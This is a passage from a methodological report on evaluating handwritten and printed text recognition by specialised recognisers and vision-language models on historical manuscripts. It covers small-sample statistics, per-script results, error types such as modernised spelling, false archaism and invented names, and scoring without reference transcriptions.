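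An archive can avoid both problems on a small scale by having someone transcribe a few dozen unpublished pages from its own collection and scoring several models on them. The archive can check every error against the image, and the models cannot have seen the transcriptions. This takes a few days for English letters, but for some scripts the archive may not find anyone who can transcribe them.

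## Experiments on scripts with few transcribed pages

Researchers who work on a rare script may have only ten or twenty transcribed pages, and they often need some of these for training. With so few pages, how they divide them between training and testing and how they estimate uncertainty can matter as much as which model they choose.

### Dividing a small set of pages

The usual solution is cross-validation. Suppose a project has fifteen transcribed pages. The researchers divide them into five groups, or folds, of three pages each. They train a recogniser on twelve pages, test it on the other three, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. Every page then contributes to the score, and no recogniser is scored on its own training pages. However, the score is an average over five recognisers, none of which is the final one trained on all fifteen pages. The five results are also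 not independent, because any two training sets share nine pages.

The score also depends on what researchers hold out for testing. If they assign lines to the training and test sets at random, the recogniser will have trained on other lines from the test pages. If they hold out whole pages, it will still have trained on the same hand. To estimate the error rate for a new writer or manuscript, they have to hold out a whole writer or manuscript. They cannot always check that they have done so. Almarshad, Alamri and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?*, note that the public version of Muharaf does not identify the writers, so the same ones may appear in its training and test sets.

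The first public Transkribus recogniser for Syriac, the script of some of the oldest Christian manuscripts, was trained on 20,381 words of a Gospel manuscript that one scribe wrote in 1554. Ishac's *The Syriac Gospels of Vienna (serto)* reports a character error rate (CER) of 5.97% on the validation set. The recogniser described in Ishac's *Syriac New Testament of Jerusalem* (2026) was also trained on a single manuscript, in a different style of script. For the two public recognisers, Transkribus gives a CER of 3.53% in one conference abstract and "as low as 3.00%" in another.

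*HTR evaluation for Syriac manuscripts (Transkribus vs Kraken)* (Benabdellah, 2026) reports much higher error rates on an eighth-century manuscript, with a CER of 21.71% for Transkribus and 28.10% for Kraken, another program for specialised recognisers. The increase cannot be attributed to the manuscript alone, because Benabdellah may not have used the two public recognisers and image resolution also had a large effect. The Digital Orientalist's *Further Public Syriac HTR Transkribus Models* (2026) reports that the project behind the public recognisers has since moved on to models for several scripts and languages.

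### What ten pages can show

Suppose that a model transcribes ten pages with these character error rates:

4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 38%

The mean is 10.0% and the median is 7%. Without the worst page, the mean would be 6.9%.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much the mean depends on the choice of pages. A program draws ten pages at random from the original ten, returning each page before the next draw, so some pages appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the mean and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these means. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) uses 2,000 such resamples.

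For the ten invented pages, the interval runs from about 6% to 17%. Most of the width comes from the worst page, which is missing from 35% of the resamples and appears three or more times in 7% of them. Without that page, the interval would be about 5.6% to 8.3%, but leaving it out would be justified only if the rest of the collection had no such pages. With one bad page in ten, the true share of such pages in the collection could plausibly be anything from under 1% to over 40%. The 6% to 17% interval is probably too narrow, because the resamples can contain only pages that are already in the test.

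A runaway output would widen the interval much further. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* also reports a mean that caps each page's error at 100%, which limits this effect.

Comparing two models takes fewer pages if both read the same ones, because researchers can resample the difference on each page. If the second model's CER were one point lower on every page, these differences would show a clear advantage, even though the two models' separate confidence intervals would overlap almost completely.

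It may seem that ten pages of 1,000 characters provide 10,000 observations. If they were independent, the standard error of an error rate *p* would be

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 10% and *n* = 10,000, the formula gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of 9.4% to 10.6%. That interval is far too narrow, because errors on the same page have common causes. A blurred photograph affects every line, and one unusual letter form can produce the same mistake forty times. The variation between the ten pages gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. Solving the formula for *n* with this figure shows that the 10,000 characters give about as much information as 90 independent ones. Ten more pages would make the estimate considerably more precise, while longer extracts from the same pages would add little.

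A narrow interval can also mislead. *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) reports an interval only 0.07 points wide, from 5,000 lines of printed Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. As the paper explains, the interval describes precision on that test set, not accuracy on other fonts or documents.

Resampling also does not reveal problems with how the researchers trained a model. Almarshad and colleagues tested whether training first on modern Arabic handwriting helps a recogniser read historical Arabic. In one run it raised the CER by 14.52 points, with an interval of 13.97 to 15.19, and in another it lowered the CER by 17.64 points. One of these runs used a lower learning rate for only one side of the comparison, and the other started from a model with undisclosed training data. In two runs without these flaws, training first on modern handwriting had almost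 no effect (−0.25 and +0.94 points).

### Three Sanskrit manuscripts

*Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (Chincholikar, Gopalan and Hasabnis, 2026) tested four vision-language models and a specialised pipeline on 39 pages. Fifteen pages come from a manuscript with a moderately complex layout, fifteen from one with dense notes and commentary around the text, and nine from one with text written in circles.

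In each of five rounds, the researchers picked three pages of a manuscript at random for training and tested on the rest. The rounds, which they call folds, are not independent because the same page can be tested in several of them. They ran the vision-language models zero-shot on the same test pages. Gemini, Claude and GPT had to return a diplomatic transcription with the coordinates of every line, while Sarvam Vision, a document service with a Sanskrit setting, returned only text.

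In the pipeline, a program finds the characters, a neural network links them into lines, the program straightens any curved lines, and a recogniser reads them. When somebody corrects a page, the neural network and the recogniser train on it, which takes just over a minute on a laptop.

The table gives the CER for whole pages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Moderate layout | Dense layout | Circular layout |
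|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35% (29–44) | 44% (38–47) | 51% (44–58) |
| Sarvam Vision | 39% (36–41) | 64% (47–79) | 144% (57–269) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% (50–80) | 85% (65–100) | 97% (90–100) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74% (73–76) | 79% (78–79) | 79% (76–82) |
| Pipeline, no training pages | 32% (30–36) | 34% (30–36) | 52% (48–56) |
| Pipeline, one page | 25% (24–26) | 33% (30–36) | 51% (47–55) |
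| Pipeline, two pages | 22% (20–23) | 29% (27–30) | 50% (45–54) |
| Pipeline, three pages | 20% (19–22) | 26% (25–27) | 48% (43–53) |
| Pipeline, three pages, lines corrected by hand | 18% (17–19) | 20% (19–21) | 36% (33–40) |

Gemini did best of the four vision-language models on every manuscript, though its interval overlaps Sarvam's on the moderate layout. The ranking of the other three varies by manuscript. Sarvam has the second-lowest CER on two manuscripts but by far the highest on the circular one, where its page CER is 1.44 (144%), with an interval of 0.57 to 2.69. Chincholikar and colleagues attribute this to runaway generation, in which the model kept producing random text.

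A single page could cause it. If eight of the nine pages had a CER of 60%, a CER of about 816% on the ninth would bring the mean to 144%. Resamples without that page would then have means near 60%, close to the bottom of the published interval. On another measure, which matches individual lines and ignores their order, Sarvam scored 63% on the same manuscript and ranked second.

Claude's wide intervals may have a similar explanation. The researchers counted a page as a complete failure if a model returned no usable answer after three retries, and a few such pages would push the average error rate towards 100%.

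Training on three pages lowered the pipeline's CER by 37.5% on the moderate layout, 22.9% on the dense one and 8.1% on the circular one. Chincholikar and colleagues conclude that after this training the pipeline did substantially better than Gemini on all three manuscripts. The CERs support this for the moderate and dense layouts, but on the circular one the difference is only three points and the intervals largely overlap.

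The comparison also favours the pipeline in some ways. The pipeline had three transcribed pages from each manuscript, while Gemini had no examples. The researchers also used the pipeline to help build the dataset, so some of the reference transcriptions may have started as its drafts. The vision-language models, from mid-2026, did not include the strongest available, such as Claude Fable 5.

Even the best automatic results leave at least one character in five wrong. Correcting the detected lines by hand took an average of 38 to 166 seconds a page and helped most on the dense and circular layouts. Much of the error on those layouts therefore came from finding the lines rather than reading the letters.

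### Nine pages of Church Slavonic

*The Devil is in the Details* (2026) compares systems on the first three pages of each of three manuscripts from the Valamo monastery, about 6,000 characters in all. The manuscripts date from the 1760s to 1787 and are in a much later form of the language than the Old Church Slavonic named in the paper's title. The main score excludes differences in capitals, spaces, line breaks and diacritics. The first three columns below are plain averages of the page results, and the last is the paper's overall figure.

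| System | Hymn to John the Baptist | Symeon the New Theologian | Prayers and notes | All nine pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR-2 1B, fine-tuned | 4.9% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 7.7% | 15.9% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| Best Transkribus recogniser | 8.2% | 39.2% | 9.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 32.0% | 23.0% | 24.7% |

The Transkribus recognisers transcribed the Symeon manuscript's decorated borders as nonsense. On the other two manuscripts, the best Transkribus recogniser was about as accurate as Gemini. Resampling the nine pages would treat the three bad pages as independent, although the borders caused the problem on all three. For conclusions about new manuscripts, the sample size is three, which is too small to estimate how often such borders will occur.

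Image preparation also affected the ranking. Upscaling the images cut LightOnOCR's CER from 13.2% to 6.8% but made one Transkribus recogniser less accurate on the decorated pages. The author then used the upscaled images for every system.

The gap between systems also depends on what the score counts. With capitals, spaces and diacritics included, LightOnOCR (21.9%), the best Transkribus recogniser (22.8%) and Gemini (24.0%) had similar error rates. On diacritics alone, the error rate was 31.1% for Transkribus and 88.1% for Gemini.

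The best result came from having Gemini correct the Transkribus transcription against the page image, which lowered the character error rate (CER) from 17.2% to 4.7%.

### Prompts adjusted on the test pages

Gemini and GPT-5 often replaced old Slavonic letters with modern ones. *The Devil is in the Details* therefore added three pairs of easily confused letters and an instruction not to modernise to the prompt. Gemini's CER fell from 10.1% to 6.1%, slightly below LightOnOCR's, and GPT-5's fell from 24.7% to 18.6%. But the new prompt was written after the errors on these same nine pages had been seen, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other manuscripts.

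In Generative Lives, the author cut a Yiddish letter from the 1940s into single lines and had Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025, transcribe them. A Yiddish scholar supplied the reference transcription because the author cannot read the Hebrew alphabet. The author went through four versions of the prompt while working on this letter and other Yiddish documents. With the last version, the first five lines had CERs between 0% and 17%. In the worst line, the model left out two short words and replaced an abbreviation for "thank God" with another pious abbreviation.

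The model badly misread the next four lines. The letter describes a locksmith's workshop and uses technical words borrowed from Russian. The model turned the start of the word for locksmith's work into the greeting "Sholom Aleichem", the word for lathes into a verb meaning "receive", and "milling machine" into "threshing machine". Telling the model what the letter was about helped, but someone who cannot read the letter would not know what to tell it.

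The first five lines contain only about 300 characters, and Gemini itself calculated the error rates. These results show that the model can sometimes read this hand. The four later lines are a better test of the prompt, but they come from the same letter, and a new writer's hand would be a harder test.

Cross-validation can also be used with prompts. Researchers can write the prompt using two manuscripts, test it on a third, and then rotate them.

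### How much each transcribed page helps

*Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts* (2025) measured how accuracy improves with training on up to 256 lines from a single writer. Kohút and Hradiš started with a recogniser trained on more than a million lines and fine-tuned it separately for each of 27 writers in Czech, German, Latin and English. For each writer, they repeated the experiment with ten random selections of training lines and always tested on the same 256 other lines. Fine-tuning on 16 lines lowered the CER by about 10% in relative terms, and fine-tuning on 256 lines lowered it by about 40%. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling writers instead of lines, which is the right choice for predicting the gain on a new writer.

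The gain varied greatly by writer. With 64 lines, the CER fell from 16.3% to 9.1% for one writer but only from 6.8% to 6.5% for another. It fell from 24.7% to 11.2%, one of the largest drops, for a writer whose transcriptions used historical characters that the recogniser had never produced. Part of that gain probably came from learning the editors' conventions rather than the handwriting.

The gain from each added training page followed no single pattern in the Sanskrit manuscripts either. On the moderate layout, the first page lowered the CER by seven points and the third by two. On the dense layout, the first page lowered it by one point and the second by four. Kohút and Hradiš also found that transcribing the lines on which the recogniser had the lowest confidence, instead of random lines, could halve the number needed for the same gain.

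These curves come from writers with plenty of transcribed text. In an earlier study, *Fine-tuning Is a Surprisingly Effective Domain Adaptation Baseline in Handwriting Recognition* (2023), Kohút and Hradiš left out results for writers with fewer than 500 training lines because those writers had too few lines for testing. Both studies also began with a strong recogniser for the same alphabet. The Sanskrit pipeline needs one too, but many rare scripts don't have one.

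Transcribed lines can also help a vision-language model without further training. In a small experiment in *The Devil is in the Details*, GPT-5 first read each line of one page unaided. A program then found the three most similar lines among the other eight pages and gave GPT-5 their images and correct transcriptions before it tried again. The CER fell from 25.8% to 15.1%, although the transcriptions of two of the fifteen lines got worse.

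Zero-shot use therefore makes sense as a first step, but the archive still has to transcribe some pages to measure its accuracy. If the archive has only ten transcribed pages, training on three leaves seven for testing, and a confidence interval for accuracy based on seven pages will be wide. Unless the zero-shot output is clearly unusable, the first few transcribed pages are probably more useful for testing than for training.

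### From one rare script to another

Success on one rare script is weak evidence of success on another, especially for vision-language models. Kargaran and colleagues tested models on 158 scripts printed in computer fonts, which they grouped into the Latin alphabet, nine other scripts that are common online, and the remaining 148. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 95.3% of the Latin samples with a CER of 5% or less, 82.7% of those in the nine common scripts, and 7.7% of the rest. Models often replaced an unfamiliar script with a similar, more familiar one, such as Devanagari for Gujarati or Arabic for the Thaana script of the Maldives. The test did not include the largest models of 2026, which may do better, but the drop suggests that a model needs a certain amount of training text in a script before it can read that script at all.

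Sanskrit, Yiddish and Church Slavonic are written here in Devanagari, Hebrew and Cyrillic, which are all among the nine common scripts. The tests above therefore mostly measure how well models handle rare hands and old forms of the language in scripts they can already read. Syriac is not one of the nine, and the good results on it come from specialised recognisers. A promising zero-shot result on Yiddish is weak evidence that the same model could read Syriac.

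Even within one script, results may not carry over from one set of manuscripts to another. According to Transkribus' *Domain-Specific HTR and Field Model Integration for 11th–12th Century Church Slavonic Uncial*, general Church Slavonic recognisers have a CER above 20% on manuscripts from the eleventh and twelfth centuries, while one trained on thirteen such manuscripts reaches 3.41%.

The benefit of training on similar material seems more likely to carry over from one script to another than any particular error rate. *Reading the Menaion with HTR* found that recognisers trained on a small, uniform set of fifteenth-century Church Slavonic matched or beat large general ones on such material. For Manchu, another uncommon script, *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites a system trained on about 28,000 word images that read 95.1% of characters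 correctly in handwritten words and 98.2% in woodblock prints. The words were already cut out of the page, so the system did not have to find the lines. Failed projects are also less likely to publish their results.

Testing only a few scripts also limits what researchers can conclude. Even if they picked three rare scripts at random, a model that could read only 37% of all rare scripts would read all three well about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. In practice the choice is not random. Researchers can test a script only if they have photographs of its manuscripts and someone who can read them, and such scripts probably also have more text online for models to learn from.

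## Studies of what the models get wrong

Two transcriptions can have the same error rate and differ greatly in value. Suppose an account book has the line *Paid Mr Harlow for 12 barrels on 3 May 1784*, and two systems return:

- *Pa1d Mr Harlow fcr 12 barrels on 3 May 1784*
- *Paid Mr Barlow for 12 barrels on 3 May 1734*

Each output has two wrong characters out of 43 and two wrong words out of ten, so both have a CER of 4.7% and a WER of 20%. A reader would notice the mistakes in the first output and could correct them without the image. The second output names the wrong man as the payee and dates the payment fifty years too early, but nothing in it looks wrong.

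Most of the detailed research on such errors uses print or typescript. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on printed Russian books. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared the recogniser TrOCR with a vision-language model on printed English books. The Uruguayan pages that Gardella and colleagues studied are mainly typewritten, some with handwritten notes. The closest equivalent for handwriting is *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses court rolls. Error rates on print are a poor guide to error rates on handwriting, but similar kinds of error occur in both.

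### Errors in names and dates

In *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) marked 5,209 names, dates, places, organisations and identifiers on the same 175 Uruguayan pages. One measure is the CER for the marked characters alone. The name and date in the invented line have 16 characters, so this rate is 0% for the first output and 12.5% for the second. Another measure, Coverage@*k*, is the share of marked items that appear in the output with at most *k* character edits. Coverage@0 requires an exact match, so it is 100% for the first output and 0% for the second.

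The table gives results for six of the 17 systems they tested. PP-OCRv5 and DocTR are traditional recognisers, and the others are vision-language models.

| System | CER | All items found exactly | Personal names found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya-OCR | 8.2% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 9.8% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 10.7% | 48.3% | 33.2% |
| DocTR | 10.8% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 11.1% | 67.5% | 51.1% |
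| Chandra-OCR 2 | 14.6% | 73.1% | 59.0% |

PP-OCRv5, DocTR and MinerU2.5-Pro have almost the same character error rate, but the share of items they got exactly right ranges from 48% to 68%. Some of the failures are minor. DocTR often got accented vowels and *ñ* wrong, and it rises from thirteenth place to fourth if readings within two character edits count as correct. That tolerance makes sense for searching the archive, but it would also accept *Barlow* for *Harlow*.

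A few pages contain a large share of the marked items, and one page has 375. This may explain why Qwen 3.6 found only 68% of the items exactly with reasoning, compared with 85% without it, even though its reasoning mode had the lower median CER per page in the earlier study. The reasoning mode probably failed on some long pages full of names.

Coverage is also unaffected by invented names, as Mariño and colleagues point out. If a page lists ten people and a model returns all ten plus two invented names, coverage is still 100%. Precision, the share of names in the output that are also in the reference, would be 10/12, or 83%. *Reading Order Independent Metrics for Information Extraction in Handwritten Documents* (2024) uses precision alongside recall, the share of names in the reference that are also in the output. Both require a person or program to mark the names in the output as well as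 in the reference.

### Five kinds of error

Errors outside names matter too. The table sorts the errors in these studies by what happened to the text and gives a measure for each type.

| Error | Example | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernised spelling | *ancient* for *antient* | Share of old spellings that the output replaces with modern ones | Needs a diplomatic reference |
| False archaism | *musick* where the page has *music* | Rate of letters or spellings too old for the page | Needs a list of forms for the period |
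| Skipped lines | A missing marginal note | Share of the reference's words missing from the output | Also counts misread words |
| Invented text | An extra name in a list | Share of the output's words missing from the reference | Also counts misread words |
| Endless repetition | The same line forty times | Runs of identical words, or output length divided by reference length | Some pages really do repeat words |

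Bag-of-words counts measure skipped and invented text. *End-To-End Measure for Text Recognition* notes that these counts vary with how a program splits the text into words. To tell an invented sentence from scattered misreadings, a researcher can align the model's transcription with the reference transcription and look for long runs of words with no counterpart.

### Modernised spelling

Vesalainen and colleagues fine-tuned TrOCR and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 195,000 lines, then tested them on about 10,000 lines from other books. The reference transcriptions kept the original spelling, including the long *s*. Qwen had a character error rate of 0.60% and a word error rate of 2.5%, compared with 1.05% and 3.9% for TrOCR.

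Qwen sometimes modernised words, turning *Antient* into *Ancient* and *imploy* into *employ*. TrOCR mostly changed letter forms, such as *Cæsar* to *Caesar*. Qwen also replaced whole words with others that fit the sentence, so *rigorously enforced* became *merely enforced*. When TrOCR lost its place, it often produced obvious nonsense, such as *jects of, see hards* for *lords of, see Lords*.

To measure this difference, the researchers checked each wrong word against a list of words found in eighteenth-century texts. A wrong word on the list is a real-word error, which a spelling checker would miss. The share of real-word errors did not clearly differ between the two models, so the claim that Qwen's errors are more fluent rests largely on selected examples. TrOCR made about 1.6 times as many word errors in total, so Qwen would have made more real-word errors only if its share of them were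 more than about 1.6 times TrOCR's. Qwen therefore probably made fewer real-word errors, as well as fewer errors that a spelling checker would catch.

Modernisation can also be inconsistent. In the Uruguayan documents, Gardella and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode corrected the misspelling *avejas* but kept *permamentes*. A historian could allow for a model that modernised every word, but cannot tell from an inconsistently modernised transcription which spellings are the writer's own.

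### False archaism

Models can also make a text look older than it is. Levchenko tested models on 1,029 pages from 428 books, published between 1752 and 1801 in the Civil font that Peter the Great had introduced early in the century. Peter's reform had removed several letters of the medieval Slavonic alphabet, but some models restored them in their transcriptions, which Levchenko calls "over-historicization". GPT-4o did this in 59% of files, often in a pattern, such as writing the old letter omega in prepositions and prefixes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5-VL rarely did it.

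Levchenko introduced two measures for such material. The Historical Character Preservation Rate covers letters of the period that have since disappeared from Russian, such as *ѣ*, or become less common, such as the hard sign *ъ*. The Archaic Insertion Rate covers the insertion of letters that were already obsolete when the books appeared, such as omega. A model that keeps every *ѣ* can still add an omega, so it can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The table gives the CER for whole pages and the error rate for the period's own letters.

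| Model | CER | Error on historical letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 5.8% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 20.7% |

Qwen 2.5-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash have similar character error rates (CER), but Gemini got about twice as many of the historical letters wrong. Even this rate doesn't show differences between letters. Gemini preserved 89% of *ѣ*s, the best result of any model, so it must have done much worse on the other historical letters.

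Levchenko suggests that the models learned from Russian texts of many periods without clear dates, and so treat any rare letter as a sign of age. The prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to preserve "the original Old Russian orthography", and Old Russian usually means the medieval language. A longer prompt in Russian, which stated that the Church Slavonic letters were absent from these books, lowered the CER of several models by up to two percentage points. Levchenko does not report whether it reduced the archaic insertions.

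It is unclear how common false archaism is in handwriting. On the nine handwritten pages of Church Slavonic described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mostly made the opposite mistake and replaced old letters with modern ones. A list of obsolete letters would also miss archaisms made of ordinary letters, such as *musick*. English has many of these, and detecting them requires comparing the transcription with the spelling on the page.

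### Skipped lines and endless repetition

Both of these errors change the length of the output, so the simplest check is to divide the output's length by the reference's. A model that stops halfway down a page has a ratio of about 0.5. The invented letter that a model read perfectly and then partly repeated had a ratio of 2.15. But the check can easily miss a single skipped line, because the ratio on a page of forty lines would still be about 0.98. It also fails if a model skips one line and invents another of the same length.

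Gardella and colleagues found omissions at the beginning, middle and end of pages. Loops of repeated text often began at long rows of dots in a document. A model's settings can cause both problems. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), Farazi, Alam and colleagues found that a low limit on output length cut off transcriptions of printed pages. On handwritten student essays, loops appeared on about 28% of pages when the program always chose the most probable next token.

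Karamolegkou and colleagues count a loop when the same token, in their case usually a word, appears at least five times in a row. This catches *the the the the the* but misses a repeated sentence. It would also wrongly flag a ledger with a row of dittos. In their test on printed Greek, extra words made up 19% of olmOCR-2's errors, and one looping page out of 90 probably accounts for most of those words.

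*Meta-DAN* (2025) warns that specialised recognisers for whole handwritten pages can also get stuck in loops, predicting the same line again and again. A recogniser that works strip by strip has a natural limit on its output.

### Invented text

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Gardella and colleagues use the term for plausible text that has no evidence in the image or contradicts it. Mistaking a damaged *e* for a *c* is instead an ordinary recognition error. The definition is sensible but hard to apply to *Barlow*, which could be a misreading of a badly formed *H* or a more familiar name that the model supplied.

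The study's clearest example involves a region of a page with no readable text. The prompt told the models to mark unreadable text, but most wrote plausible words instead, and different models wrote different words. This suggests the words came from the models' knowledge of language. The models also added people to clearly legible lists of names and replaced some people and countries with others. The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it does not show how common they are.

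To investigate where such errors come from, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared how probable each token was with and without the image. If the probability barely changed, the image had little influence on the token. When olmOCR-2 replaced a Greek word with a different real word, the substitution depended less on the image than the model's ordinary misreadings did. The opposite was true for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a fluent error does not always mean that the model ignored the page. The method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and it worked for only three of the five models in the study.

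Few studies count hallucinations in transcriptions of handwriting. Boillet and colleagues tested models on five handwritten pages and recorded two hallucinations for DeepSeek-OCR, one for GPT-5.1 and none for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. With so few pages, a model with no recorded cases could still hallucinate on as many as about 45% of pages.

### Handwritten court rolls

Zhang and colleagues trained recognisers on English court records in heavily abbreviated Latin, dating from 1272 to 1461, and tested them on 20 cases. Their main recogniser had a word error rate of 17.8%. They then gave its output to Gemini 3 Pro without the image and asked it to correct the mistakes, which lowered the rate to 11.9%.

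Palaeographers on the team examined one difficult case from an earlier roll. They distinguished misspellings that a reader can easily understand, incomprehensible words, and misleading errors, which are wrong words that make sense in context. In the first four lines, the recogniser made ten errors, one of them misleading. After Gemini's correction there were four errors, three of them misleading. For example, the recogniser had correctly read *ea*, which is especially clear in the manuscript, but Gemini changed it to *eam*. Four lines are far too few to estimate a rate. The researchers advise against using the corrected version without the recogniser's original output beside it.

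The team also trained TrOCR on the same material. It had a lower WER than the main recogniser (16.3% against 17.8%) but a higher CER (6.9% against 6.0%), so its wrong words contained more wrong characters on average. The palaeographers found that it often guessed a grammatical Latin word that did not belong in the case. Comparing CER with WER is therefore an easy check that can warn of such guesses. On printed English, by contrast, TrOCR was the more literal of the two models. On these rolls, TrOCR, which generates its text in sequence, was compared with a recogniser that works strip by strip.

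When Gemini 3 Pro transcribed the 20 cases directly from the images, it invented text in nine and returned nothing for two. The researchers identified the nine by their wrong line counts, then confirmed that the output contained text that was not in the manuscript. Of the remaining nine, three had a WER below 30%, while two had the right number of lines but were useless, with WERs of 88% and 94%. The prompt probably worsened the results, because it told the model to give its best guess at uncertain readings instead of marking them as uncertain.

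Other work on handwriting points the same way but offers less detail:

- *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) reports a WER of about 6.2% for a Latin court record. The output had the wrong date and the name *Baryngton* where the scholarly edition has *Elryngton*. Capital *B* and *E* look alike in this hand.
- *Lighthouse* (2026), on the papers of the civil rights journalist John Henry McCray, describes pilot transcriptions as fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable for names of people, organisations and places. It gives no error rates.
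- *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* cites research on birth certificates in which models trained to transcribe and standardise middle names could invent them for people who had none.

### Whether newer models make fewer hidden errors

The best evidence on successive models comes from Levchenko's tests on printed books, where the results vary by company. CER fell by about 20% from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the error rate on historical letters fell by about 60%. The corresponding drops from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 were 14% and 18%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on either measure. In the two families that improved, errors on historical letters, which a modern reader might overlook, fell at least as fast as errors in general.

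Size seems to help in a similar way. On the printed Greek pages of Karamolegkou and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B made about 392 errors per 1,000 words, and in 24 of them it replaced the word with a quite different one. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B made about 200 errors, including 8 such replacements. The two traditional recognisers made about 9 such replacements each. The vision-language models' replacements are harder to notice because they were typically real words, while those of the traditional recognisers typically were not.

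There is less evidence for handwriting. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not produce a reasonable transcription of any of their court cases, while Gemini 3 Pro sometimes could. This is clear progress, but readers would quickly reject a transcription that is wrong throughout and are more likely to trust one that is 80% right. On Humphries and Leddy's easier English documents, most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors changed the text to something more usual, which makes them harder to notice.

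The share of hidden errors can rise even when their number falls. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 10,000 words, 20 of them hidden, and a newer one makes 20 errors in the same text, 12 of them hidden. The number of hidden errors has fallen by 40%, but their share has risen from 20% to 60%. The newer transcription is better but harder to check, because the reader has only eight visible errors as a warning, compared with 80 in the older one.

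The studies therefore suggest that newer models usually make fewer errors of both kinds, but that a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to see. None of the studies includes the leading models of late 2026, and none classifies the errors that several generations of models make on the same handwritten pages. The court rolls would suit such a test because Zhang and colleagues have published their transcriptions and a way to classify errors by severity, although models may have been trained on the published transcriptions.

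## Judging a transcription when no reference exists

Archives mostly use these models on pages that nobody has transcribed, so they have nothing to compare the output with. About 12,000 letters to and from Heinrich Bullinger survive, and roughly 3,000 of them have no transcription. The Swiss manuscript platform e-manuscripta listed about 45,000 items of correspondence in 2022, and only 313 of them had a transcription.

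*Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures and sets out an archive's options: transcribe a new sample, rely on the confidence scores that some recognisers attach to their output, or find a way to score the output without a reference. More recent work adds comparisons between models and checks on the arithmetic in a document. An archive may want to know how accurate the transcription of the whole collection is, which of several models did best, or where the errors are, and few methods can be used to answer all three questions.

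### Scores based on the language of the output

A poor transcription usually contains strings that are not words. The simplest score, the token ratio, is the share of words in the output that also occur in a lexicon, here a list of words from other texts in the same language:

token ratio = output words found in the lexicon / all output words

The character n-gram ratio is the same fraction for every run of *n* characters. Ströbel and colleagues tried runs of two to seven.

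Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of *N* words,

PPL = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ P(*w*ᵢ | the preceding words)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. Ströbel and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which considers only the four preceding words. Pseudo-perplexity instead uses a masked language model such as BERT, which learns by filling gaps in sentences. A program hides each word in turn and records the probability that the model gives it from the words on both sides:

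PPPL = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ | all the other words))

For both measures, a lower value should mean a better transcription.

To find out whether it does, the researchers trained 56 Transkribus recognisers on between 30 and about 20,000 lines of sixteenth-century handwriting. They had trained several on each of the smallest amounts of text and kept only the best of these, which left 32, and they added two existing recognisers. They ran all 34 on three sets of Latin lines that had a reference, then ranked them by CER and by each score. The lexicon and the 5-gram model came from about 206 million words of Latin web text, from which the researchers had removed "Lorem ipsum" filler. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the CER ranking and each score's ranking, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

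| Score | Gwalther's poems (433 lines) | Letters by many writers (825 lines) | One letter by Gwalther (57 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 7-character runs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 5-character runs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3-character runs | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity, 5-gram model | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Pseudo-perplexity, multilingual BERT | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
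| Pseudo-perplexity, Latin RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

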